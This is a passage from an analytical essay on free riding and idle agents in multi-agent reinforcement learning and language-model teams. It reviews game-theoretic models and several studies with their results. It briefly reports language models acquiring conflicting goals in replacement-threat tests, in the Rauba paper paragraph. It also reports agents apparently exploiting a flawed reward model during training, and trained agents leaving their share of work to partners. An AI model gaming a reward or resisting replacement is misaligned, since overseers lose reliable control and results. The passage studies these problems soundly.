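This verdict depends on counting the reward once. If the object's position matters separately to each robot, the total should include its value to both. Forces of 5 then give −25 in reward and −25 in costs, a total of −50, while forces of 6 give −9 and −36, a total of −45. The best force is now 6, or 2ā/5, and the equilibrium force of 5 is too low because each robot considers its own benefit from a better position but ignores the other's.

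| Force of each robot | Reward R | Total cost | Surplus, R counted once | Total, R counted for each robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −12.5 | 25 | −37.5 | −50 |
| 6 | −4.5 | 36 | −40.5 | −45 |

Economists who study public goods usually count in the second way. If a street lamp lights the way for 50 residents, its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Gilles and colleagues count like this, and prove that in a broad class of such games the players' total effort in equilibrium is never above the social optimum and is often below it. Counting the reward once makes more sense for robots that one company trains to move one object, because the company benefits only once from having the object in the right place, even if its software sends the score to two robots. But if each agent acts for a different person, and all those people benefit from the result, every benefit counts. For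 instance, agents working for two tenants might arrange the repair of a shared boiler, which would warm both flats.

Whether the reward is counted once or once per agent also affects how to judge a remedy that Qu and colleagues propose. Their agents are "strategically risk-averse", meaning that each prepares for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than expected. In the robot game, this raises each robot's average force to ā/(3 − τε), where τ measures risk aversion and ε the amount of deliberate randomness in the robots' behaviour. Qu and colleagues call this a "free lunch" because each robot's expected payoff at first rises with τ. When τε is 0.5, the force reaches 2ā/5, which is best if the reward is counted separately for each robot. If the reward is counted once, raising the force above ā/3 lowers the total payoff.

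### When one worker is enough

In another of Qu and colleagues' games, two agents each receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces an agent's payoff by 0.4. If one agent works, the other should stay idle, because its work would not increase the reward. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one agent works, one for each possible worker.

In a third equilibrium, each agent works with 60% probability. An agent always gets 0.6 if it works, and if it idles it gets 1 when its partner works and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.6. Neither agent can therefore do better by changing how often it works.

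| Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One works, one is idle | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Each works 60% of the time | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is efficient for one agent to stay idle and, unlike the conclusion about the robots, this holds whether we count the reward once or once for each agent. If we count it once for each agent, the total surplus is 1.6 when one agent works and 1.2 when both do. Yet Qu and colleagues' measure of free riding, the difference between the two agents' costs, is 0.4 when only one works. The same measure is zero in the third equilibrium, although the surplus is lower there and both agents are idle 16% of the time.

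Qu and colleagues also object that idle agents may later have to work with other partners. Two agents that have each learned to leave the work to a partner fail when they are paired, and their training experiments show large losses from this. In this small game, suppose a designer trains many pairs, each with one worker and one idle agent, and then mixes them at random. Half the new pairs will have one worker, a quarter will have two, and a quarter will have none. The average surplus is 0.35, which is still higher than the 0.2 from pairs in which both agents always work. But a quarter of the mixed pairs fail completely, so the comparison depends on the value of success. If success were worth more than 1.6 instead of 1, it would be better to have every agent work.

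### When the theorem applies again

Hidden effort alone doesn't make Holmström's theorem apply. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) describe things a supervising agent may be unable to see, such as the documents its sub-agents have read and the reasoning behind their reports. They accept that this hidden information does no harm if the sub-agents' incentives fully match the supervisor's, but argue that language models can acquire conflicting goals. Their evidence comes largely from simulated tests, such as ones in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced. Such goals would be a different problem from Holmström's, since an agent working alone could have them too.

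#### Splitting the reward but not the costs

The theorem does apply if the trainer divides the reward among the agents but still gives each agent the full penalty for its own effort. This could happen by accident, for instance if the trainer divides the reward by the number of agents to keep scores comparable between large and small teams, but leaves the penalty per token unchanged.

When each agent receives an equal share of the reward (αᵢ = 1/n), the potential in Gilles and colleagues' formula becomes R minus n times the total cost. The agents therefore behave like a team that receives the whole reward but faces costs n times as high. If each of the two robots receives half of R, it pushes with a force of 3.75 instead of 5, and the surplus falls from −37.5 to about −42.2. The trainer can restore the first best by dividing the costs by n as well.

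Malenfant used the hidden-hazard game to test how language models respond to such a split. An agent that looked up its partner's hazard again gave up its local reward of 0.35 and incurred a query cost k. With scripted partners, the team succeeded if the agent looked up the hazard and failed otherwise. Success brought a total reward of 1, of which the agent received a share α. The team therefore gained from the query whenever 0.35 + k was less than 1, but the agent gained only if α was greater than 0.35 + k.

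Malenfant varied the share and the query cost over 3,015 decisions for each model. The share at which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra began to make the query in most cases was close to the predicted one, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Sol never made the query when its share was 0.05 below the threshold and always did when its share was 0.05 above. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 made the query in most cases at every share and cost. Fable made it in 98% of the cases in which it lost by helping, and Opus in 46%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the partner. The experiment shows that some models follow the incentive Holmström described when they are shown the payoffs. It doesn't show what they would learn from training on a divided reward,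 because Malenfant did not train them for this test.

Malenfant also predicts what happens when both agents choose freely and split the prize equally. Each then gets 0.50 if both hazards are revealed, and another 0.15 if its own decision is correct, which depends on its partner's warning. With a query cost of 0.10, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner makes the query | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
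| Agent makes the query | 0.55 each | Agent −0.10, partner 0.50 |
| Agent does not | Agent 0.50, partner −0.10 | 0.35 each |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to help, but also for neither to help, and an agent should help only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will. At query costs between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would still be better off if both helped than if neither did, but both helping is no longer an equilibrium. At a cost of 0.20, for example, each agent gets 0.45 if both help and 0.35 if neither does, but an agent that stops helping while its partner still helps gets 0.50.

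The agents would have the same payoffs, and so the same incentives, if a trainer copied a reward of 0.50 to both instead of dividing a prize of 1 between them. But suppose team success is worth 0.50 in total and the query cost is 0.10. Mutual help then yields a surplus of 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.60, while mutual idleness yields 0.70 from the two local rewards, so idleness is efficient. To decide whether agents are free riding, we therefore need to know what success is worth to whoever set the task, as well as what each agent receives for it.

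#### Paying agents with something scarce

A trainer can give the same score to every agent, but money paid to one agent can't also be paid to another. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models a principal who pays a learning agent, such as an insurer who gives discounts to a client. Each payment raises the agent's reward and lowers the principal's by the same amount. If such a principal had several agents, paying each one the full value of the result would cost several times what the result is worth.

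AI agents could be in this position if they belong to different companies. Suppose four companies' agents complete a job together, and the companies split the customer's fee equally while each pays its own computing bill. An extra check by one agent would cost its company $10 and raise the fee by $20. The four companies together would gain $10, but the one that paid for the check would receive only $5 of the increase and lose $5 overall. An agent trained to maximise its own company's profit would learn to skip the check. Agents trained by a single company would learn the same thing if their reward were a share of a fixed pool of computing time and they had to use some of their own share to do the work.

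## Idle agents that learning produces without any private incentive

Zhang's survey of language-model teams lists "free-riding" and the "lazy agent" as a single failure of shared rewards. But some agents become idle even when they have nothing to gain by free riding, because each receives the whole reward and loses nothing individually by working. The cause then lies in how they learn. The reward may be too noisy for an agent to find out which of its actions help, the agents may settle into habits that no agent can gain by changing alone, or the training formula may favour exchanges in which one agent does little.

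### A faint signal in a large team

Suppose each of n agents chooses at random between a useful action, which adds 1 to the shared reward R, and a harmful one, which subtracts 1. An agent that switches from the harmful action to the useful one raises R by 2, however large the team is. But R also varies with everyone else's choices. Each choice has a variance of 1, so the sum of n independent choices has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. The covariance between one agent's choice and R is 1, so their correlation is

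1/(1 × √n) = 1/√n.

The correlation is 0.5 for four agents and 0.1 for 100.

Holmström's 1/n is the fraction of any extra output that each agent receives when the team divides the output equally. This division reduces what an agent gains from a useful action, but it doesn't change the correlation because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

| Agents | Gain from switching to the useful action, reward copied | Same gain, reward divided equally | Correlation between one agent's action and the reward, in both cases |
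|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

More experience helps an agent learn despite the noise. The agent needs about 4(n − 1) attempts for the average difference between its two actions to reach twice the standard error, which is 12 attempts in a team of four and 396 in a team of 100. Holmström's problem remains even with more experience, because an agent with a private cost would only learn more precisely that it gains by slacking.

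Single training updates show the same effect. Suppose an agent has just taken the useful action, and training compares R with its average of 0. In a team of four, R is above average 50% of the time, exactly average 37.5% of the time and below average 12.5% of the time. When R is below average, training makes the useful action less likely. In a team of 100, R is below average 42% of the time. The updates still make the useful action more likely on average, but they largely cancel out.

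The problem is worse when the team is rewarded only if every agent acts correctly at once. If ten agents each act correctly half the time, independently, about one attempt in 1,000 is rewarded. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a simple cooperative game in which the probability of a training step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

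In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured the noise in agents' updates in a game where each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources and all agents share the penalty for congestion. The variance of each agent's update rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

They also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers. With two agents, two standard methods that learn from the shared reward did about as well as a method that adds guidance from an engineering model of a well-balanced system. With ten agents, the standard methods scored −29.4 and −28.7, while the guided method scored −9.7 (scores closer to zero are better), even though the standard methods trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. This gap may overstate the harm from noise, because the engineering model also gives the agents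 knowledge about good solutions.

### A test that holds the incentive fixed

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) separated noise from incentives more cleanly. Each team had nine agents, all based on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, that answered school mathematics problems. A program picked one of the nine answers at random, and the team earned 1 if that answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

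Each team contained copies of the same agent that learned from different signals. One copy learned from the shared reward, and another from a form of difference reward, which is the shared reward minus an estimate of what the team would have earned without that copy. Both signals produce the same update on average, so any systematic difference in learning must come from noise.

For one agent role, the second signal had 41% as much noise as the shared reward in a team of three, 15% in a team of six and 9% in a team of nine. In the nine-agent teams, the copy trained with the less noisy signal was more accurate in 24 of 30 comparisons across three learning rates. At the highest of those rates, four of the ten copies trained on the shared reward finished more than 5 percentage points below the untrained model, while none of the copies trained with the less noisy signal did.

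In teams of three, a signal somewhat less noisy than the shared reward no longer had an advantage. It raised accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for the shared reward. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for idleness in a pair of agents unless something else makes the reward unusually noisy.

The copies that got worse in this experiment still answered every question, though less accurately, so they were not idle. Noise either leaves an agent close to its starting behaviour or makes that behaviour drift, with no built-in bias towards doing nothing. An agent becomes idle in this way only if it starts out doing little or drifts into it, for example because most of its possible actions contribute nothing.

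### Why a larger team may learn less

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that sharing a reward can also make learning easier, using an environment of four locations. Visiting one location switches on a reward that an agent can then collect at another. A lone agent earns nothing when it visits the first location, and after training it achieved only 25.2% of the best possible reward. When two agents shared their rewards, one could visit the first location while the other waited to collect, so the visit earned a reward immediately. The pair reached 66.5% of the best possible reward for two agents.

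Larger teams performed worse relative to their optimum. Their members visited the switch too often and the reward location too rarely, and came to value all their actions about equally. Radke and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Their model gives each teammate the average of the team's individual rewards, which approaches a constant as the team grows. They conclude that the reward eventually carries no information about what the agents did.

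Multiplying the average reward by n would not restore the share of the variation due to one agent. In the example with random actions, this share is the square of the correlation, or 1/n, whether the trainer averages the rewards or adds them up.

Radke and colleagues found a similar pattern in Cleanup, a game in which agents pick apples that grow back only if somebody cleans a nearby river. The average reward was highest in teams of two and four. In the team of four, two agents cleaned different parts of the river and two picked apples. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch and added few apples. A measure of activity would not have detected their low contribution, because they were busy.

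The scores in Cleanup are harder to interpret because the average per agent falls when a larger team picks the same number of apples, even if no agent has learned badly. The duplicated cleaning is better evidence of poor credit assignment than the lower average.

### Two workers who both stop

Agents can also become idle when the reward has no noise at all, like the two robots that had to lift a table together. Suppose a similar pair receives a shared reward of 1 if both work, 0 if neither does and −1 if only one does, perhaps because half-finished work does damage. Neither has a private cost. If an agent's partner works with probability p, the agent can expect

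- p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from working;
- −p from staying idle.

Working is better for an agent only if its partner works more than 1/3 of the time. If the partner works 20% of the time, the agent's expected reward is −0.6 from working and −0.2 from idling. Training therefore makes the agent work less, which gives its partner less reason to work, and both end up idle. If both start by working half the time, the expected reward is 0 from working and −0.5 from idling, so the same training leads both to work all the time.

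An idle agent saves nothing here, so this is not free riding. A more accurate estimate of the reward would not stop it from idling, because idling is the better choice while its partner idles.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a harsher version of the trap. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table, where k is zero or negative.

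| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents start by trying actions at random and explore less as they learn. If k is −100, A and C each earn an average of (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 against a random partner, while B earns 0.67. Both agents therefore favour B early on. Once both play B, neither can gain by changing alone, and they will almost certainly keep playing B for a reward of 2. B earns more than A or C against a random partner whenever k is below −8. As k approaches zero, the agents become more likely to reach one of the outcomes worth 10.

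Letting the agents observe each other's actions hardly helped. They learned the value of each combination of actions, and their estimates showed that the outcome was poor, but they still chose the best response to what their partner had been doing. Claus and Boutilier had more success with an optimistic rule. With k at −10, ordinary learners sometimes ended up with a reward of 2. Agents that judged an action by the best result it could bring, weighted by the chance that the partner would play the matching action, reached 10 every time. The rule works by making agents try actions that currently look bad, so they lose some reward during training.

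### How the "lazy agent" got its name

The original "lazy agent" described by Sunehag and colleagues arises in a slightly different way. One agent learns something useful before the other does. The second agent's exploration then interferes with the first and lowers the team's reward, so training discourages that exploration and the second agent learns to do nothing.

They illustrate this with a two-player football team whose shared reward is the number of goals, an example they credit to Hausknecht's 2016 doctoral thesis. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each time the weaker player takes a shot the better one could have taken, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot, and it never gets the practice that might have made it just as good.

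The weaker player's restraint is efficient at the players' current level of skill. The team loses out later if two good scorers would have been harder to defend against than one. Private incentives do not cause this, since even a central learner, which maximises a single reward, can produce a lazy agent.

Agents that learn separately also receive what Sunehag and colleagues call "spurious" rewards, which a teammate earned out of their sight. If one agent's delivery earns the team 5 points while another agent wanders in a corner, the second agent's training credits the wandering for the reward.

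### Value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues proposed value-decomposition networks as a remedy. Their agents learn by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the Q-value of each action, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. In a team of two, the Q-value should depend on both agents' actions, a₁ and a₂, and on what each has observed so far, h₁ and h₂. A value-decomposition network assumes that it is approximately a sum of two parts:

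Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂).

Training proceeds as follows.

1. Each agent's network calculates its own part from that agent's observations and action.
2. The program adds the parts together and compares the sum with the team's actual reward plus its estimate of later rewards.
3. It adjusts both networks to reduce the error in the sum. Neither network has a separate reward of its own.
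4. After training, each agent simply picks the action with the highest value in its own part. This also maximises the sum, so the agents no longer need a central controller.

In the delivery example, the carrying agent's network can learn to predict the 5 points from its own observations. The sum is then already correct when the points arrive, so training has no error to fix and gives the wandering agent no credit. When Sunehag and colleagues plotted the two parts for a trained pair, each rose mainly before its own agent's pick-ups and deliveries.

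Value decomposition was tested on seven tasks in small mazes, with two agents that could see only four squares ahead and two to each side. In Fetch, the team earned 3 points when an agent picked up an item and 5 when it delivered it. In Switch, the agents had to pass each other in narrow corridors. In Checkers, apples were worth 10 points if one agent ate them but 1 if the other did, and lemons subtracted the same amounts. Each type of agent trained ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes each time. Averaged over the tasks, agents with value decomposition clearly outperformed both separate learners and centrally controlled pairs.

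Decomposition did not always prevent idleness. In the single-corridor version of Fetch, one agent still became lazy if the two had separate networks. The pair learned the task perfectly when both used the same weights and each received a label for its role. With shared weights, whatever one agent learns is immediately available to the other, so the second cannot fall behind in skill. But sharing weights caused problems in Checkers, where the same apple had very different values for the two agents. Shared weights also did not prevent idleness in *ReMA*'s pair of language-model agents, because their different prompts, like role labels, allowed one model to behave in two ways.

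The experiments compare rewards but do not measure how much each agent contributed, so the higher scores may come partly from better credit assignment for agents that were already active.

A sum of one part per agent also cannot represent every team's reward. In the game with two workers, the values for "both work" and "neither works" add up to 1 + 0 = 1, while those for the two cases with a single worker add up to −2. If the reward were such a sum, these totals would be equal. A decomposed network therefore learns values that depend on what the partner usually does, and if the partner is mostly idle, the network still ranks idling above working. Yang and Liu also note that such methods fail when the true values do not fit the assumed form. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that fixed amounts of credit for individual agents can add up to the value of every possible group only if the agents do not interact.

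### A formula that favours short exchanges

The team that miscounted the arrangements of ELLIPSE had only two language models and a clear final score, so noise from a large team cannot explain the blank reply. Zhang and colleagues blame a term in *ReMA*'s version of GRPO that divides the update from each exchange by its number of turns, T, so that long exchanges do not dominate training merely because they contain more turns.

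This division has a side effect. Let Zₜ be the update that turn t would contribute before the division, so that its actual contribution is gₜ = Zₜ/T. Now take two continuations of the same conversation that earn the same final reward, a short one with T_S turns in total and a long one with T_L. The ratio of the sizes of their contributions is

‖gₜ(short)‖ / ‖gₜ(long)‖ = (T_L / T_S) × ‖Zₜ(short)‖ / ‖Zₜ(long)‖.

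By the theorem, the short exchange affects training more unless Zₜ is at least T_L/T_S times as large for the long one. For example, if the undivided updates are equally large, a correct two-turn exchange reinforces its choices twice as strongly as a correct four-turn one.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that the division favours short successes and long failures. The short exchange gets a larger update, so a negative advantage pushes it down more. This contradicts their claim that training penalises the short exchange less when both fail.

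The way the exchange began determines which effect dominates, because GRPO compares each attempt with the average of all attempts at the same problem. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, but 80% succeed after a good opening and 20% after a poor one, however many turns follow. After a good opening, the average advantage is 0.3. Dividing by the number of turns gives 0.15 for a two-turn exchange and 0.075 for a four-turn exchange, so training favours an early finish. After a poor opening, the same calculation gives −0.15 and −0.075, so training favours carrying on.

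If a planning agent often solves the problem in its first message, the reasoning agent has many chances to help end the exchange quickly by returning a blank or repeating the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that exchanges with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than others during the first 20 training steps. This supports their explanation but does not prove that the division caused the replies.

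### Measuring the idle agent's influence

In their test for idleness, Zhang and colleagues block the model's access to a message by suppressing attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. They measure the shift in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability with access to the message and q is its probability without.

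Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. If blocking the message changes this to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. If it changes only to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002, and the message hardly mattered. A misleading message can change the next step just as much as a good one, so a high score does not mean that the message was helpful.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During *ReMA*'s training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew. The table shows the pair's scores on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

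| Version of the pair | Correct answers on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with *ReMA* | 74.4% |
| Trained with *ReMA*, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with the full method of Zhang and colleagues | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of three problems, so it is weak evidence that idleness did harm. The lack of any improvement is stronger evidence, since training is supposed to raise the score. The prompt included instructions for the reasoning agent never to return a blank and for the planning agent not to calculate the final answer itself. These instructions narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

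### Repairing the formula

The full method, which Zhang and colleagues call Dr. MAMR, makes three changes to *ReMA*:

- It no longer divides by the number of turns.
- It adds a score for influence. The program deletes a message and measures how the probability of the next message changes, then averages the result over messages with nearly the same meaning from other attempts. The aim is to reward influential messages, but the printed formula gives them *lower* scores, probably because of a misplaced sign.
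- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier messages and start again. The agent earns a bonus if discarding them makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable.

With this method, the influence of both agents grew during training. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 58.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks. A single agent trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.1%, and *ReMA*'s two agents did worse than that, at 52.0%. *ReMA*'s reward also collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps, which the new method avoided.

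When Zhang and colleagues tried the more obvious remedy of keeping *ReMA*'s formula and using a separate model to score every turn, training collapsed after only 30 steps. They suspect that the agents had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model.

They also removed the changes one at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version (7 billion parameters) | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
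|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReMA* | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Full method | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Full method, but still dividing by turns | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Full method without the influence score | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| Full method without restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

Restoring the division lowered the score on all four benchmarks, as the theory predicts. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms, such as the 6.7 points on AIME24, which are two of its 30 problems. Removing the influence score lowered scores at least as much, so the division is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison also doesn't show how much idleness the division causes by itself, because it reports accuracy instead of influence and includes no version of *ReMA* with only the division removed.

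## Free riding when effort has a private cost

Agents can become idle even when effort has no private cost. An agent that is idle when effort does have a private cost is therefore not necessarily free riding, because it might have been idle without the cost.

### Where private costs come from

Training can make effort privately costly in several ways.

| Cost | Example | When it is private |
|---|---|---|
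| Movement or force | A charge for each step a robot takes | When each agent pays for its own steps |
| Collisions | A charge for bumping into a teammate | Only partly, because the teammate's moves also matter |
| Tokens | Reading a draft and writing comments on it | When each agent pays for its own tokens |
| Delay | Time spent checking a result | When each agent pays for its own time |
| Forgone reward | Helping a teammate instead of doing a paid task | When the agent cannot do both |

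A penalty for delay can discourage useful work even when every agent receives the whole reward. Suppose three agents search different archives at the same time and take 40, 60 and 90 seconds. The team has to wait 90 seconds for the slowest agent, so the fastest could spend another 50 seconds checking its results without delaying the team. A penalty on each agent's own time would discourage this check, but a penalty on the time the team takes to finish would not. If the agents worked one after another, every extra second would delay the team, so both penalties would discourage the check equally.

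### Two cooks, one of them idle

Qu and colleagues add private costs to a grid world based on the cooking game Overcooked. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, pick up onions at two places and carry them one at a time to a pot. Both agents receive 1 point whenever either picks up an onion and 10 points whenever either delivers one. Each agent loses 0.2 points for every move it makes but nothing for standing still, and collisions carry a penalty of 2 points.

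Thirty pairs of agents trained with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each agent runs its own copy of a common policy gradient algorithm. In every pair, one agent ended up avoiding movement while its partner did the work.

The private cost is too small to explain the idleness by itself. Even a trip from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner and back takes only 16 moves and reduces the agent's reward by 3.2, while a pick-up and a delivery add 11. Since each agent receives the whole reward, an idle agent would gain by making the trip unless it got in its partner's way. The idleness was also inefficient. Pairs trained with another method earned more reward in the same grid, and both agents in those pairs worked.

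A likelier explanation is that the private penalties discourage movement early in training, before the agents have learned to deliver. An agent that moves about without completing deliveries is penalized for every step and may collide with its partner, while an agent that stands still avoids the step penalty and is rewarded for its partner's deliveries. Qu and colleagues' further experiments vary other settings but not the private penalties, so they do not show whether the agents would have become idle without the penalties.

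Free riding did the most harm when agents were paired with new partners. Qu and colleagues paired every trained agent with agents from other training runs and plotted the average rewards on a grid. For IPPO agents, high and low rewards formed a checkerboard, because an idle agent did well with a worker but failed with another idle agent. A team's training score does not reveal this problem, since each idle agent has trained only with a partner that learned to work for it.

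### Guarding against a partner's failure

Qu and colleagues' remedy, strategic risk aversion, makes each agent prepare for a partner that does worse than usual. Let xᵢ be agent i's policy, x₋ᵢ its partner's actual policy and Uᵢ its expected payoff. A risk-averse agent maximises

min over p of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, p) + KL(p, x₋ᵢ)/τ],

where p is an imagined policy for the partner and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the imagined policy and the actual one. The second term penalises scenarios that differ greatly from the partner's actual behaviour. A larger τ weakens this penalty, so the agent takes unlikely failures more seriously.

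In the game where one worker is enough, an agent gets 0.6 if it works, whatever its partner does. If its partner works 95% of the time, the agent expects 0.95 from staying idle, so an ordinary agent stays idle. With τ = 5, the worst scenario is one in which the partner works only 11% of the time. An idle agent would get 0.11 in that scenario, and the penalty for the scenario being unlikely adds 0.46. The total is about 0.575, which is less than the 0.6 from working, so working is now better.

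Qu and colleagues train such agents with strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO), which gives each agent an adversary in place of its partner. The adversary learns to lower the agent's reward but incurs a penalty for departing from the real partner's policy. An agent that relies on its partner's deliveries loses reward when the adversary stops making them, so it learns to deliver onions itself. SRPO used the same number of environment interactions as IPPO.

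In the Overcooked grid, agents trained with SRPO shared the work and did about as well with new partners as with their own. When Qu and colleagues lowered τ far enough, one agent in each pair became idle again. Rewarding agents for more random behaviour without including an adversary did not make them reliable with new partners.

### What the free-riding theorem guarantees

Qu and colleagues also prove that, in a symmetric two-player game with a shared reward and private costs, no equilibrium has a large difference in effort if the agents are risk-averse enough. They measure free riding as the difference between the two agents' expected costs.

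1. Each agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness, with weight ε, so each takes every action with at least some small probability. No imagined policy for the partner can therefore have an unlimited penalty.
2. As τ grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero. Each agent then behaves almost as if it faced the worst possible partner, whatever its real partner does.
3. The game is symmetric, so the best policy against the worst possible partner is the same for both agents. Both end up close to this policy, and therefore close to each other.

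No equilibrium can have a cost difference greater than δ if

τ > 2(ε ln m + v)(c_max − c_min)² / (ε²δ²),

where m is the number of actions, v is the range of possible payoffs and c_max − c_min is the range of costs. The published formula has ε instead of ε² in the denominator because a step in the proof drops a factor of ε.

The guarantee is very loose. In the one-worker game with ε = 0.2, it rules out cost differences above 0.1 only when τ exceeds about 1,230, although the unequal equilibria disappear once τ reaches about 0.8.

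Equal effort can also lower the surplus. Without risk aversion, the unequal equilibria of this game have one agent working 88% of the time and the other 20%, for a surplus of 0.47. At τ = 0.8, both work 60% of the time and the surplus is 0.36. As τ grows further, both approach working 95% of the time, and the surplus falls to 0.24 because they duplicate each other's work.

Guarding against an idle partner can make both agents idle. In Malenfant's hidden-hazard game, an agent does worse by helping an unhelpful partner than by also refusing, so refusing is the safest choice. If both agents refuse, their costs are equal, so Qu and colleagues' measure would record no free riding. Risk aversion encourages effort when one agent's work can replace the other's, but it can discourage effort when each agent's work is useful only if the other also works.

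### Fragile teams without private costs

Agents also did badly with new partners in tasks where Qu and colleagues describe no private cost. In Tag, two chasers both receive a reward when either catches a runner. Pairs trained with IPPO caught the runner often but did much worse with unfamiliar partners or against a new runner. Pairs trained with SRPO scored slightly lower in training but held up better under these changes. Qu and colleagues describe some of the IPPO policies as free riding, but a chaser that saves nothing by hanging back does not fit the economists' definition of the term.

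In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give one another hints. Agents can develop private conventions for these hints that new partners do not understand. SRPO agents again coped better with new partners than IPPO agents did. Misunderstood hints can also ruin a team's game, so a low score with new partners does not by itself show that any agent was idle.

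Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models to debate school mathematics problems. Each model first answers alone, and then both revise their answers twice after reading each other's. A problem counts as solved only if both final answers are correct. The table shows the results for models that had trained with other partners.

| Pair (billions of parameters) | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
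| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.9% | 73.2% |

SRPO did better in every pairing, but the scores do not measure how much each model contributed. The smallest SRPO model was right only 40.5% of the time when paired with a weak model that lacked this training. When it was paired with the largest model, both were right 87.3% of the time, so the small model must often have adopted its partner's answer. Copying a better answer is sensible, even though it contributes no work. SRPO probably helped here by teaching models when to distrust a partner, which is a different skill from doing their share of the work.

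### Paying to warn a partner

Malenfant's game tests more directly whether agents respond to a private cost. Each of two agents chooses from a list of options whose values are visible, but one option is secretly unsafe. In one example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe, so the correct choice is the one worth 8. Only the second agent can discover this, and to do so it must make a query and give up the local reward for answering a simple question of its own. It can then post a warning, which the first agent has to use correctly. The second agent depends on the first in the same way.

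In the test with scripted partners, helping increased a model's own payoff only when the share was above the threshold α* = 0.35 + k, where k is the query's cost. The next table shows how often each model made the query when helping changed its own payoff by the stated amount.

| Model | Loss of 0.05 | No change | Gain of 0.05 | All cases with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
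| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron differed mainly when helping did not change their payoffs. Opus helped more often when the loss was larger, which a cost-benefit calculation cannot explain. Muse, like Fable, usually helped at a loss, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

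#### When both agents choose freely

Malenfant also let the models play the whole game without scripted partners, at different query costs.

| Query cost | Sol makes the query | Opus makes the query | Fable makes the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 55.6% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0% |

Between costs of 0.15 and 0.30, Sol and Opus often helped even though each could have gained by stopping while its partner continued. They largely stopped only when mutual help no longer benefited the pair. Fable was generous in the scripted test, but here it rarely helped once the query had a noticeable cost, and its teams never succeeded at any cost level. In the scripted test, a query always rescued the team, whereas here it was useful only if the partner also did its part. Fable also often failed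 to give its answers in the required format, which lowered its success for reasons unrelated to incentives.

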